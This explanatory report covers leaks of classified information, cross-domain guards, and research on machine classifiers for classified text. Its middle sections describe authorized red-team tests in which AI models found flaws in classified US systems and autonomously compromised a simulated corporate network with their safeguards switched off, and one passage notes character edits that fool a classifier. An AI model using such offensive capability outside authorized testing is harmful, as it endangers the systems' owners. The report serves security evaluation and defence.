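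Jack Teixeira, a computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, leaked secrets without using a disc. From 2022 he shared them with a chat group on Discord, a service popular with video-game players. At first he typed out what he had read at work, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

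The Air Force's inspector general found in December 2023 that some of Teixeira's colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report all they knew. Night-shift staff could be alone for hours, and the unit had no controls to monitor what they printed. A cross-domain guard cannot inspect paper carried out of a building, but print monitoring and tighter limits on what a technician could open would have helped.

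Retyping classified information also removes its marking, even when the person doing it means no harm. In March 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the times of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Another official had added a magazine editor to the group by mistake. In December the department's inspector general reported that the details matched an email marked Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals. Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details, but the inspector general found that his use of the app broke department policy and put the operation at risk.

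A guard's dirty-word filter would probably have missed the same text, because the text had no marking and a list of forbidden words is unlikely to include ordinary clock times. A reviewer who knew about the operation would have recognized the times at once, although a junior reviewer might have hesitated to stop a message from the defense secretary.

### Content the sender did not see

In February 2022 an official at the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's authorized systems. It concerned Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament in July 2025 that the official believed the file contained the names of 150 applicants, when it contained information connected with 18,714. The file had about 33,000 rows, according to court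 documents, and the official had not seen most of them.

The ministry did not notice the leak for about eighteen months, until somebody posted part of the data on Facebook in August 2023. The government then obtained a court order that banned the press from reporting the breach or the order itself. The order stayed in force until Healey's statement, so the public learned of one of Britain's most serious data losses more than three years after it happened.

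Official accounts do not mention a guard on the route the email took, but a guard's format checks are good at catching this kind of mistake. A 200-row limit, for example, would have blocked the 33,000-row file without any filter having to work out who the people were. A guard could also have copied only the visible cells into a new spreadsheet. A dirty-word filter would have been much less useful, because sites do not include the names of 18,714 applicants in their word lists.

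The Police Service of Northern Ireland made a similar mistake in August 2023 while answering a freedom of information request for the number of staff at each rank. The police published a spreadsheet with the answer on one worksheet. A second worksheet, which nobody had noticed, listed the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff. Armed groups in Northern Ireland still target police officers. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the force £750,000 in 2024.

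Several people had handled that file before its release, and none of them caught the extra worksheet. Reviewers can only check what the software shows them. A rebuilt copy with every worksheet and row laid out, or a simple count of the cells, would have made the mistake obvious.

In 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, posted its screening manual on a government contracting website. Staff had covered some of the text with black rectangles but left it in the file, a mistake the NSA had warned about in 2005, and readers could recover it by copying and pasting. Converting the pages to images would have removed the covered text, and a person reading the extracted text before publication would have caught it.

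The three files came from ordinary office work. Nothing in the official accounts indicates that they came from networks at Secret or above, but SIPRNet users have the same kinds of software and can make the same mistakes.

### Secrets without markings, and mail to the wrong address

Spills caused by a wrong label are difficult to document because a mislabeled item looks like a correctly labeled one. To find one, somebody with the right knowledge has to read a large amount of mail afterward. The FBI did this when it investigated the private email server that Hillary Clinton used as US secretary of state from 2009 to 2013.

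The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that investigators had identified 81 email chains on unclassified systems that contained information classified at the time of writing. None had a classification heading, and investigators found only three with any classification marking, a "(C)" for Confidential beside at least one paragraph.

A filter searching for markings would have missed nearly all of these messages. A list of code names might have caught a few more, but people discussing a sensitive subject on an unclassified system have a reason to avoid its code name. The emails are a real-world version of the logistics officer's sentence about the armored brigade.

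The State Department also disputed some of the intelligence agencies' judgments about whether particular emails contained secret information. Measuring a filter's misses on real prose requires a set of correct answers, and the experts would have given different answers for some of these emails.

In July 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Johannes Zuurbier, a Dutch entrepreneur who managed Mali's internet domain, had collected about 117,000 misdirected messages since January. The senders had typed Mali's ".ml" instead of the US military's ".mil". None of the messages was marked classified, but they included medical records, maps of bases and travel plans for the Army's chief of staff.

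The Pentagon said it already blocked mail from its own .mil accounts to .ml addresses. Many of the stray messages, however, came from travel agents, contractors and other agencies, whose mail did not go through the Pentagon's address filter.

An address filter can also check how many recipients a message has. In September 2021 the British Ministry of Defence's Afghan resettlement team emailed 245 people with all their addresses visible to every recipient. The Information Commissioner's Office later fined the ministry £350,000 for this and two similar incidents. A rule that held any message with more than, say, ten visible outside addresses would have stopped the September email. Such a rule would rarely delay legitimate messages, because few people have a good reason to send that kind of email.

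### What Mythos did to classified systems

None of the people in these cases had to defeat a guard's software. They were careless or disloyal or, in the 2008 case, had plugged in an infected drive. In June 2026, a US senator suggested that AI systems could now break into classified networks directly.

On June 11, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

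Later that month, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic had worked with American intelligence agencies on a test, and that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. This did not mean the model had exploited them in that time, the official said. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

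Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the event was a red-team test of the government's own systems, not an outside breach. Some people on social media had taken Warner's words to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* adds that the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks.

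Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that the remark should not be taken literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, which gave him a reason to choose a dramatic example.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But their claim offers little reassurance to the owner of a guard, because it means other models can do much the same.

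Warner and the anonymous official could both be accurately describing the same test. Warner may have used "broke into" to summarize "found vulnerabilities in", or the model might have exploited the flaws later. If the testers gave Mythos an account on SIPRNet and it took over a file server there, it broke into a classified system without crossing a guard. If it started on the internet and reached SIPRNet, it must have got through or around whatever separates the two. The public accounts do not establish where the test started, and none of them mentions a guard.

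### The Zero Energy test

The best public measurements of AI models' ability to break into networks come from a simulated company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", practice networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

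Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the office network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months, and AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

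| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

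The two models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, so their success did not depend on known attacks. AISI had not seen models behave this way on its ranges before. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network had automatic defenses but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can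 do once inside.

The models had no internet access, which made the test harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a lower limit on what the models can do.

A company's office network is a very different target from a guard. Staff need to log in to dozens of office systems, and an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach another. A guard runs a small set of programs, accepts only certain kinds of data and often sits behind a diode. Zero Energy did not test a model against a guard or a similar device.

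### Cheaper attackers and slower repairs

The results undermine some older assumptions about who attacks guards. The Canadian message filters that BAE Systems submitted for evaluation in 2006 had to resist only attackers with average expertise and few resources. A hundred attempts on a network like Zero Energy would come to roughly $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. An attacker would still need a model without working safeguards and enough access to the target to make the attempts.

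NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warns that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In guards, the complicated programs that parse Word files and images are far more exposed to this change than diodes or records with four fixed fields. Being better at finding software flaws does not make it easier for an attacker to reverse a diode or fit more secrets into such a record.

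Redundancy also loses some of its value when AI helps attackers find flaws. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in one image filter. If a guard has two filters and the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw in both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If an AI system raises the chance for each filter to 50 percent, the chance for both rises to 25 percent. Two filters are still better than one, but the attacker's chance of defeating both has grown a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for a single filter.

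Defenders can use the same models. Many of the experts who wrote about Mythos said they regularly used other AI models in security audits. A guard's vendor could use such models to search its own filters for flaws before sending the filters to a laboratory. The vendor has the source code, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

Repairing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours, but a full laboratory assessment of a guard takes six to nine months, according to Owl Cyber Defense. A small fix should need much less testing, but until a site has approval to install the fix, it must either run the guard with a known flaw or disconnect it.

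## Classifiers trained to recognize classified text, 2010 to 2026

Someone has to write a dirty-word list by hand, but a trained classifier learns which features go with each classification from texts that officials have already marked. If classifiers could do this reliably for ordinary prose, they could take over from people some of the reading that guards do not yet automate.

Researchers cannot publish experiments on current secrets, so nearly all have used old declassified government papers or the American diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning leaked.

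### Canada's 2010 study

In *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, Brown and Charlebois (2010), of Canada's defence research agency, reported what they believed were the first published accuracy figures for automatically recognizing classified text. They took their documents from the Digital National Security Archive, a collection on American foreign policy in which many documents still show their original markings. They used 248 documents on Afghanistan in the 1980s, 176 on China in the 1990s, and 262 on the Philippines from 1973 to 1981. Half of each set was unclassified, and the other half was Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which the researchers treated as one class.

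The programs read only the abstracts, which are short summaries of the papers. A typical run worked as follows.

1. The program splits each summary into words, drops common ones such as "the", and ignores the order of the rest.
2. It gives each word a weight, equal to the number of times the word appears in the summary multiplied by log(total summaries ÷ summaries containing the word). In the Afghan set, a word that appears three times in one summary and in 31 of the 248 summaries has a weight of 3 × log(8). A word that appears in every summary has a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0.
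3. A learning algorithm uses these weights to separate the two classes. One of the three that the study tried, naive Bayes, estimates how common each word is in classified and in unclassified summaries, then multiplies the estimates for all the words in a new summary to find the better fit.
4. The researchers train the program on nine-tenths of the summaries, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every summary has been in a test.

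In the first experiment the programs were right 74 to 82 percent of the time, and tuning raised the best result to about 84 percent. The programs made one kind of error more often than the other. On the Philippine papers, for example, naive Bayes was right 79 percent of the time. It missed 7 percent of the classified summaries but would have blocked 35 percent of the unclassified ones.

In the Afghan set, the word "refugee" was the strongest sign that a document was classified. The subject is not secret in itself, so the program had apparently learned which subjects officials tended to classify in one country and one decade. Brown and Charlebois checked this by training the programs on two countries and testing them on the third. In many cases the results were hardly better than guessing.

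Time had a similar effect. Programs trained on Philippine papers from the years of martial law did clearly worse on papers from 1982 to 1986. Another set of programs, built with three methods, learned from papers on Cuba written before the missile crisis of October 1962. Two of the methods held up on papers from the crisis itself, but all three did very badly on papers from the following two months. They called more than 75 percent of those papers classified when only half were, possibly because the crisis had made so much public. A military operation can lose its secrecy even faster, as the armored brigade's crossing does when people see the brigade on the bridge.

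The study proposed sorting documents by topic and then applying a classifier trained on that topic. A program could sort documents among the three countries with 98.7 percent accuracy. The method requires marked examples for every topic, which a new operation does not have.

Letting the program answer "unknown" also helped. Combining two methods could cut its error rate to 10 percent if it left 23 to 36 percent of the summaries unlabeled, depending on the country, but people would then have to read those summaries.

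### Readable word lists and the author's own sources

Engelstad and colleagues, from the Norwegian circle that worked on signed labels, took up the problem in *Automatic Security Classification with Lasso* (2015), using papers from the same American archive. Lasso is a statistical method that can reduce a classifier to a short list of words that a person can read.

It gives each word a weight, positive if the word points to classified text and negative if it points the other way. A document's score depends on the sum of the weights of its words. Lasso chooses the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

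prediction error on the training documents + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

Here β₁ to βₙ are the weights, the bars denote absolute value, and λ is a number that the designer chooses. Every nonzero weight adds a penalty to the total, so a word gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the error by more than the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and a larger λ gives a shorter list of words.

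A security officer can inspect such a list. If "refugee" had a large weight, the officer could see that the program had learned to recognize a subject rather than classified text, and could remove the word. Most other kinds of classifier are much harder to check. But a learned list is still a word list, and like a handwritten one, it can't take into account facts such as the north hangar having been built for fighters.

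Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2016), in *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*, tried to use some of the context that a document's text alone doesn't provide. Their checker compares a new document with the documents its author had brought into the same working environment. Suppose a logistics officer opens a brigade's movement order, which is Secret, and then writes a report about a bridge and labels it "Unclassified". A general classifier examines only the report. The Norwegian checker also compares it with the movement order, and can flag the report if the two are too similar.

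The team studied leaks that simple matching would miss, such as when somebody summarizes a secret document, rewrites it, or pastes a few paragraphs into a new file. The checker detected wrongly labeled documents of this kind better than methods without the extra context. However, it needs a working environment that records everything people import, and it has nothing to compare if the author heard the secret information over the telephone. It might also block a harmless report because its author had read something secret that morning for a good reason.

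The group's 2017 paper applied this approach to guards and tested it on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents. Kongsgård and colleagues also warned that a person who wants a document to pass may be able to manipulate the verdict of a naive learned checker. *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large* (Sariçiçek and Dener, 2026) describes a later experiment by Kesenek and colleagues in which altering individual characters in the documents cut a neural network's accuracy from about 99.5 percent to 55 percent. A method designed to resist such changes held up much better. Accuracy on unaltered documents is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform against an insider.

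### NATO and the human auditors

NATO had developed the idea of an Information Clearing House, where staff would review documents before they passed between security domains. In *Devil in the details*, Richter and Wrona (2017), who worked for NATO's communications agency, wanted to know whether freely available software could speed up that review.

The researchers had more than 30,000 declassified NATO documents, which covered over thirty years and had originally been Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It chose the right level for nearly 80 percent of the test documents, about the same as a proprietary system in an earlier NATO study. The researchers had aimed for 80 percent but acknowledged that this target was arbitrary.

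Because the collection contained no unclassified documents, the programs could only sort classified papers by level. Their accuracy does not measure how often they would pass classified text to an unclassified network.

The scanned text was full of misread letters, but the programs did best when the researchers left the errors in, and fell to about 70 percent after cleaning. The cleaning may have removed useful words. The errors may also have been clues to a document's origin, such as the typewriter or the archive box, in which case some of the 80 percent had little to do with content.

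The study's more lasting contribution was to score the direction of errors as well as their number. Labeling a Secret document Top Secret is mostly an inconvenience, while labeling it Confidential could cause a leak. Richter and Wrona counted one point for each level a label was off, kept separate totals for labels that were too high and too low, and suggested that a real system give more weight to those that were too low.

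They considered replacing the human auditors "currently unfeasible" because accuracy was well below 100 percent and NATO's security accreditation rules were an obstacle. They proposed instead that a program suggest a label and show its confidence level, so that staff could concentrate on the doubtful cases. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions* (2023) examined how such suggestions affect the people who mark documents. It advised designers to consider the model's accuracy and how much of its output to display.

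### Recall, F1 and the rare Top Secret document

Later studies mostly use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One of the first was Google's BERT, which turns a passage into numbers that reflect each word's context. Researchers can train it further to sort documents.

- **Recall** is the share of the items in a class that the classifier finds. A filter with 70 percent recall for classified text misses the other 30 percent.
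- **Precision** is the share of the items the classifier puts in a class that really belong there.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either of them is low.
- **Macro F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Bass, Albanese and Zampieri (2024) released DISC, which they described as the first openly available dataset for security classification. They had asked earlier researchers for their data without success. DISC contains 2,450 papers on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines from the archive that the Canadians had used: 146 Top Secret, 1,341 Secret and 963 in the lowest class.

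Five methods had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.98 when they only had to separate classified from unclassified text. BERT tied for first with a much simpler program that counted words, which suggests the two groups differed a good deal in vocabulary, and perhaps in subject.

Of the 146 Top Secret papers in the dataset, 132 are about China, so a classifier could improve its score on that class by learning to recognize papers about China. The text is also not quite original, because a language model repaired the scanning errors. In one memo, the model changed the scanner's "September 3f" to September 3, although the original might have been September 30.

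Human markings are another source of doubt. BERT labeled a summary about Taiwan's air defenses classified, but the archive lists it as unclassified. Bass and colleagues take this as evidence that people classify inconsistently, since military capabilities are usually secret. They may be right, but a report on air defenses can also rest entirely on published sources, and the summary wouldn't show whether this one did.

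DISC's designers also point out that judging each paragraph is not enough, because classification by compilation can occur within a single document.

Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, used DISC for a harder test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defense research center. Their classifiers had to choose among several classification levels. The best was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, which found over 70 percent of the Top Secret papers and had a macro F1 of 0.75. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of them.

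There were very few Top Secret papers. If a test set held a fifth of them, it would contain about 29, and missing one would lower recall by more than three percentage points. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that the training data was small and the human labels were uncertain. They suggest giving future classifiers access to official classification guides, the documents that tell staff which facts about a program are secret.

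If a classifier has 70 percent recall for Top Secret, whether a guard would release the other 30 percent depends on the labels the classifier gave them and the networks the guard connects. If the classifier labels a Top Secret paper Secret, a guard between SIPRNet and the unclassified NIPRNet would still stop it, but a guard between JWICS and SIPRNet, where Secret text may pass, would let it through. To predict how a classifier would do at a particular guard, an evaluator needs to know which wrong labels it assigned, which neither recall nor macro F1 shows.

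### Seventy percent recall in real traffic

Most of these tests use collections in which classified documents are common. Such documents should be rare on a release path, because most people who send an item believe it may be released.

Suppose a guard handles 10,000 items, of which 100 are classified. Its classifier catches 70 percent of the classified items and wrongly stops 5 percent of the rest.

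| | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 classified items | 70 | 30 |
| 9,900 harmless items | 495 | 9,405 |

The guard stops 565 items, 495 of them false blocks, so a reviewer will find about seven harmless items for each classified one. The 30 misses are worse, because nobody reviews an item the guard has already released.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because only 1 percent of the items should be withheld. This classifier labels 9,475 of the 10,000 items correctly, or nearly 95 percent, but a guard that released everything would be correct 99 percent of the time.

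F1 is less misleading, but it depends heavily on how common classified text is. Here, precision is 70 ÷ 565, or about 12 percent, and F1 is about 0.21. If the same classifier were tested on 100 classified and 100 harmless items, it would stop 70 classified items and 5 harmless ones, giving a precision of 93 percent and an F1 of 0.80. An F1 of 0.80 from a balanced test should therefore not reassure the owner of a guard.

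### Markings left in the training text

Officials often write a document's classification in its text as well as in its heading. A classifier trained on such documents may learn to detect "(S)" at the start of a paragraph, which a dirty-word filter can do with far less computation.

Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, measured how much explicit markings help a classifier. They took 16,000 of the cables on WikiLeaks and removed three kinds of clue: letters such as "(C)" beside paragraphs, phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and standard notices about distribution. A simple word-counting classifier was right 99.0 percent of the time on the raw cables and 86.3 percent on the cleaned set. The two sets were different selections of cables, so the markings probably explain most of the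 difference, but perhaps not all of it.

The hard cases for guards are messages with no markings, like most of the classified emails from Hillary Clinton's server. A classifier trained on marked text could score almost perfectly in laboratory tests and still miss nearly all such messages.

On the cleaned cables, BERT was the most accurate of six methods, at 89.1 percent. BERT and a word-counting method each found 86.7 percent of the sensitive cables. BERT was more accurate than that method because it raised fewer false alarms, but it was no safer for use in a guard, where missing a sensitive cable is the greater danger.

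The test also defined "sensitive" more broadly than a guard would. It included cables marked "Limited Official Use", which is not one of the three levels of classification. The sensitive cables were much longer, with a median of 276 words against 64 for the rest. The team found that length alone predicted sensitivity poorly, but a classifier could still have used it as one clue among several.

Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed up a month later with *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, which addressed a weakness in the first test: BERT had processed only about the first 200 words of each cable. The new system processes the beginning and the end, combines BERT with a related model, and lets the two readings influence each other before it classifies the cable. This raised recall to 92.0 percent. The full version,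 which reached 93.5 percent, also scores the whole text separately and uses a small language model to examine any disagreement between the two results on a long cable.

Recall that high comes with many false blocks when few items are classified. The published figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the non-sensitive cables and that the new system, without its language model, wrongly flagged about 11 percent. At the guard with 10,000 items, 100 of them classified, BERT would miss 13 classified items and wrongly block about 800 others. The new system would miss 8 and wrongly block about 1,060.

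The follow-up's results are less encouraging for the Canadian and NATO researchers' proposal to send only the doubtful cases to a person. The new system was wrong about 1,484 of the 16,000 cables, and its wrong answers often had confidence scores as high as its right ones. Many of both scored between 0.9 and 0.98, so a reviewer who looked only at low-confidence items would miss many of the mistakes.

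Both studies divided the cables at random, so the training and test sets covered the same embassies, subjects and years. Given the Canadian results, their classifiers would probably score lower on a new subject.

Sariçiçek and Dener report higher numbers. They trained a version of DeBERTa on two collections after replacing the markings with a neutral placeholder. It correctly sorted 96.1 percent of 9,005 leaked cables into three levels, and 92.1 percent of 24,706 papers from the State Department's published history of American foreign relations into four. The macro F1 scores were also above 0.9, so the model did not do badly on the rarer levels.

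They checked which words most influenced the model's decisions and concluded that it relied on diplomatic content. But the placeholders still showed where markings had been, and the model could have used them as a clue if classified cables contained more of them. Zainab and colleagues ran a stricter test by deleting the markings without leaving a trace.

In the same survey, Sariçiçek and Dener describe a study by Heintz and colleagues intended for an automated guard. The study used 101,142 documents from the State Department series and found that classifiers did better when given information about a document as well as its text. On a system-high network, however, a guard could not accept that information without verifying it.

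### Tests of large language models

The classifiers described so far are small models trained for one task. Sariçiçek and Dener also trained three freely downloadable general-purpose language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same documents. The best was right only 64.5 percent of the time. The researchers call the gap "structural". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three small models that were all well behind the best systems when the paper appeared in June 2026.

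*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested larger models. The paper focuses on TorchSight, a system built on a 27-billion-parameter model that an organization can run on its own computers. Dobrovolskyi compared it with four commercial models from 2025, giving all of them the same instructions and up to 6,000 characters of each document. The 1,000 test documents were artificial and fell into seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and "confidential" material, which included military orders and intelligence.

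| Model | "Confidential" documents put in the right category | Safe documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 100% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61% | 22.4% |

The commercial models raised many false alarms. Even at Claude Opus 4's rate, a guard checking 9,900 harmless items would block about 2,200. Ordinary mail would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the test deliberately included safe documents that looked dangerous, such as tutorials with made-up passwords. Better instructions for each model might also have reduced the number.

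The figures for "confidential" documents are hard to apply to guards. Claude Opus 4 might have put some of the 39 percent it misclassified into another sensitive category, so it would not necessarily have released them all. But the category's examples include Top Secret markings, so a model could have scored well by reading the markings, the same weakness that inflated results on the raw cables. A set of 48 fixed text patterns found none of the confidential documents, but those patterns were mostly for things like card numbers and passwords, and a guard's dirty-word list would have done better.

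TorchSight had an advantage on the test because its developer had trained it on the test's own categories. GPT-4 generated about 59 percent of its training examples. On 500 documents from public collections, TorchSight's accuracy was 93.8 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but those collections contained no confidential category. Two people rechecked 200 of the test documents and found 25 on which TorchSight and the official answer disagreed, including 15 where the official answer was wrong.

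*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) comes closer to a real decision about release. Under American freedom-of-information law, agencies may withhold passages that record officials' deliberations before a decision. The researchers used a small language model that runs on consumer hardware to find such sentences. They wanted a model that an agency could run itself because officials often cannot send unreleased documents to an outside company's servers.

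The study compared eight ways of instructing the model. The best combined step-by-step reasoning with examples based on earlier errors. It did better than older classifiers on recall and on F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight, and came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost commercial model. The result suggests that instructions and well-chosen examples can partly replace thousands of marked documents, which would be useful for a new military operation. But a sentence and its surroundings are usually enough to tell whether it records a deliberation, and usually not enough to tell whether a bridge closure reveals a brigade's route.

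No published experiment appears to have tested a frontier model from late 2026 on formerly classified documents. Newer models may do better than those from 2025, which had poor results, but their progress in other fields is no substitute for measuring how often they miss classified text.

### Old papers and current secrets

Declassified papers are not a representative sample of classified text, because officials have judged that they can now do little harm. The most sensitive papers from the same period may still be classified. Officials did not select the leaked cables for release, but none of the cables was Top Secret, and all of them are diplomatic reports, whereas a guard may have to handle maintenance requests, chat messages and very short notes on subjects such as bridges.

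A newer model's training data may also have included the test documents, since the cables and many of the archive's papers have been public for years and language models are trained on huge amounts of public text. The model could then classify a famous cable from memorized text, which it could not do with a newly written order.

The markings are unreliable, which affects the scores. Brown and Charlebois cite expert testimony to Congress that about half of military-related American documents were classified too highly. A classifier trained on such documents will learn to overclassify. If it correctly labels one of them harmless, the test will count that as a miss.

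The Canadian researchers pointed out that nobody knew how well people would do on the same tests. A classifier that misses 10 percent of classified documents might still miss fewer than a tired reviewer. A fair comparison would give both the same recent items and score both against answers from experts who know the operations involved.

An agency could run that comparison on its own networks. Brown and Charlebois noted that the results of any experiment on classified documents would also be classified, so governments may already have much better evidence than the public does, encouraging or not.

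## Where a language model could sit in the release path

By late 2026, language models were running on American classified networks, but no public source appears to describe an approved guard that contains one. Details of approved guards are mostly restricted, so such a guard could be in use without the public knowing.

### Language models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks at "Impact Level 6", which hold information up to Secret, and "Impact Level 7", which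 hold more tightly restricted data. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details.

The official announcement says the models will help staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions. It does not mention using them to decide what may leave the network.

Some classified systems already used language models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models after a dispute over contract terms. That included the work on Maven, a military data system that the company Palantir helps run.

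The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, is for unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform in its first five months, and that ChatGPT became available on it in August after months of security testing. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. If writers on SIPRNet pick up the same habit, a model will have shaped many reports before they reach a guard.

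Vendors mostly present guards as a way to protect AI systems. Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* describes guards that keep poisoned data out of AI systems and stop leaks from them. The Nextgov commentary *Bridging the gap* (2025) recommends cross-domain solutions to help agencies use AI when their data sits on separate networks. A research abstract on Inknowvation does promise an "Artificial Intelligent Cross Domain Solution" that would comply with Raise the Bar and could become part of the Navy's existing cross-domain solution. But the abstract is undated, describes a plan, and does not mention a language model.

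### ACME and the labels that guards trust

The Pentagon's most relevant public project is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided classification tools that the Air Force developed. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of it within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was reporting a rollout.

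If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for "original" classification decisions, in which an official decides for the first time that a fact is secret. Hundreds of officials are authorized to make these decisions. In an August notice, the Air Force blamed their old software for outdated documents, high error rates and frequent overclassification. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* adds that the Air Force wants to share data faster between military units. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the trial would use.

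A language model can affect what a guard releases without any change to the guard. If ACME wrongly recorded the brigade's route as unclassified, officers could mark reports "Unclassified" in good faith, and a guard that relies on labels would find each label valid and correctly signed. ACME is not a guard, and nothing public connects it to one.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labeling errors. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified facts.

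### What one error would do in each of five roles

The risk of using a language model depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Role | What one error does | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rules offline | Puts a bad rule in the ruleset, where it affects every matching item | Tests and reviewers, before the rule goes live |
| Extra filter that can only block | Stops a harmless item, or lets through a secret that every other check has passed | Complaints about the false block; usually nothing for the miss |
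| Adviser to a human reviewer | Pushes the reviewer toward the wrong decision | The reviewer |
| Sanitizer that rewrites text | Produces new text that contains a secret or a mistake | Later filters, or a person who compares the two versions |
| Sole authority for release | Releases a secret | Nothing before the release |

### Drafting rules that people and programs then check

A model that drafts rules reads official guidance and proposes part of a ruleset, which people then check and install in an ordinary guard. The model has no further role after that, so it never handles live traffic.

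AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* describes Battering Ram, an AI-based program the Air Force has been building to digitize security classification guides, many of which exist only on paper. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, wanted a database that lists the conditions under which each fact is unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. According to FedTech (2025), a Navy official named Voelker wanted an AI agent to draft rules about who may open which data, with security managers still assigning the access rights.

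Suppose a guide says that any link between a road closure and the movement of a combat unit is Secret. A model could turn this into proposed rules for the bridge records:

- Drop the field that names the unit.
- Allow only standard weight limits.
- Hold any series of closures that moves along one road within two weeks.

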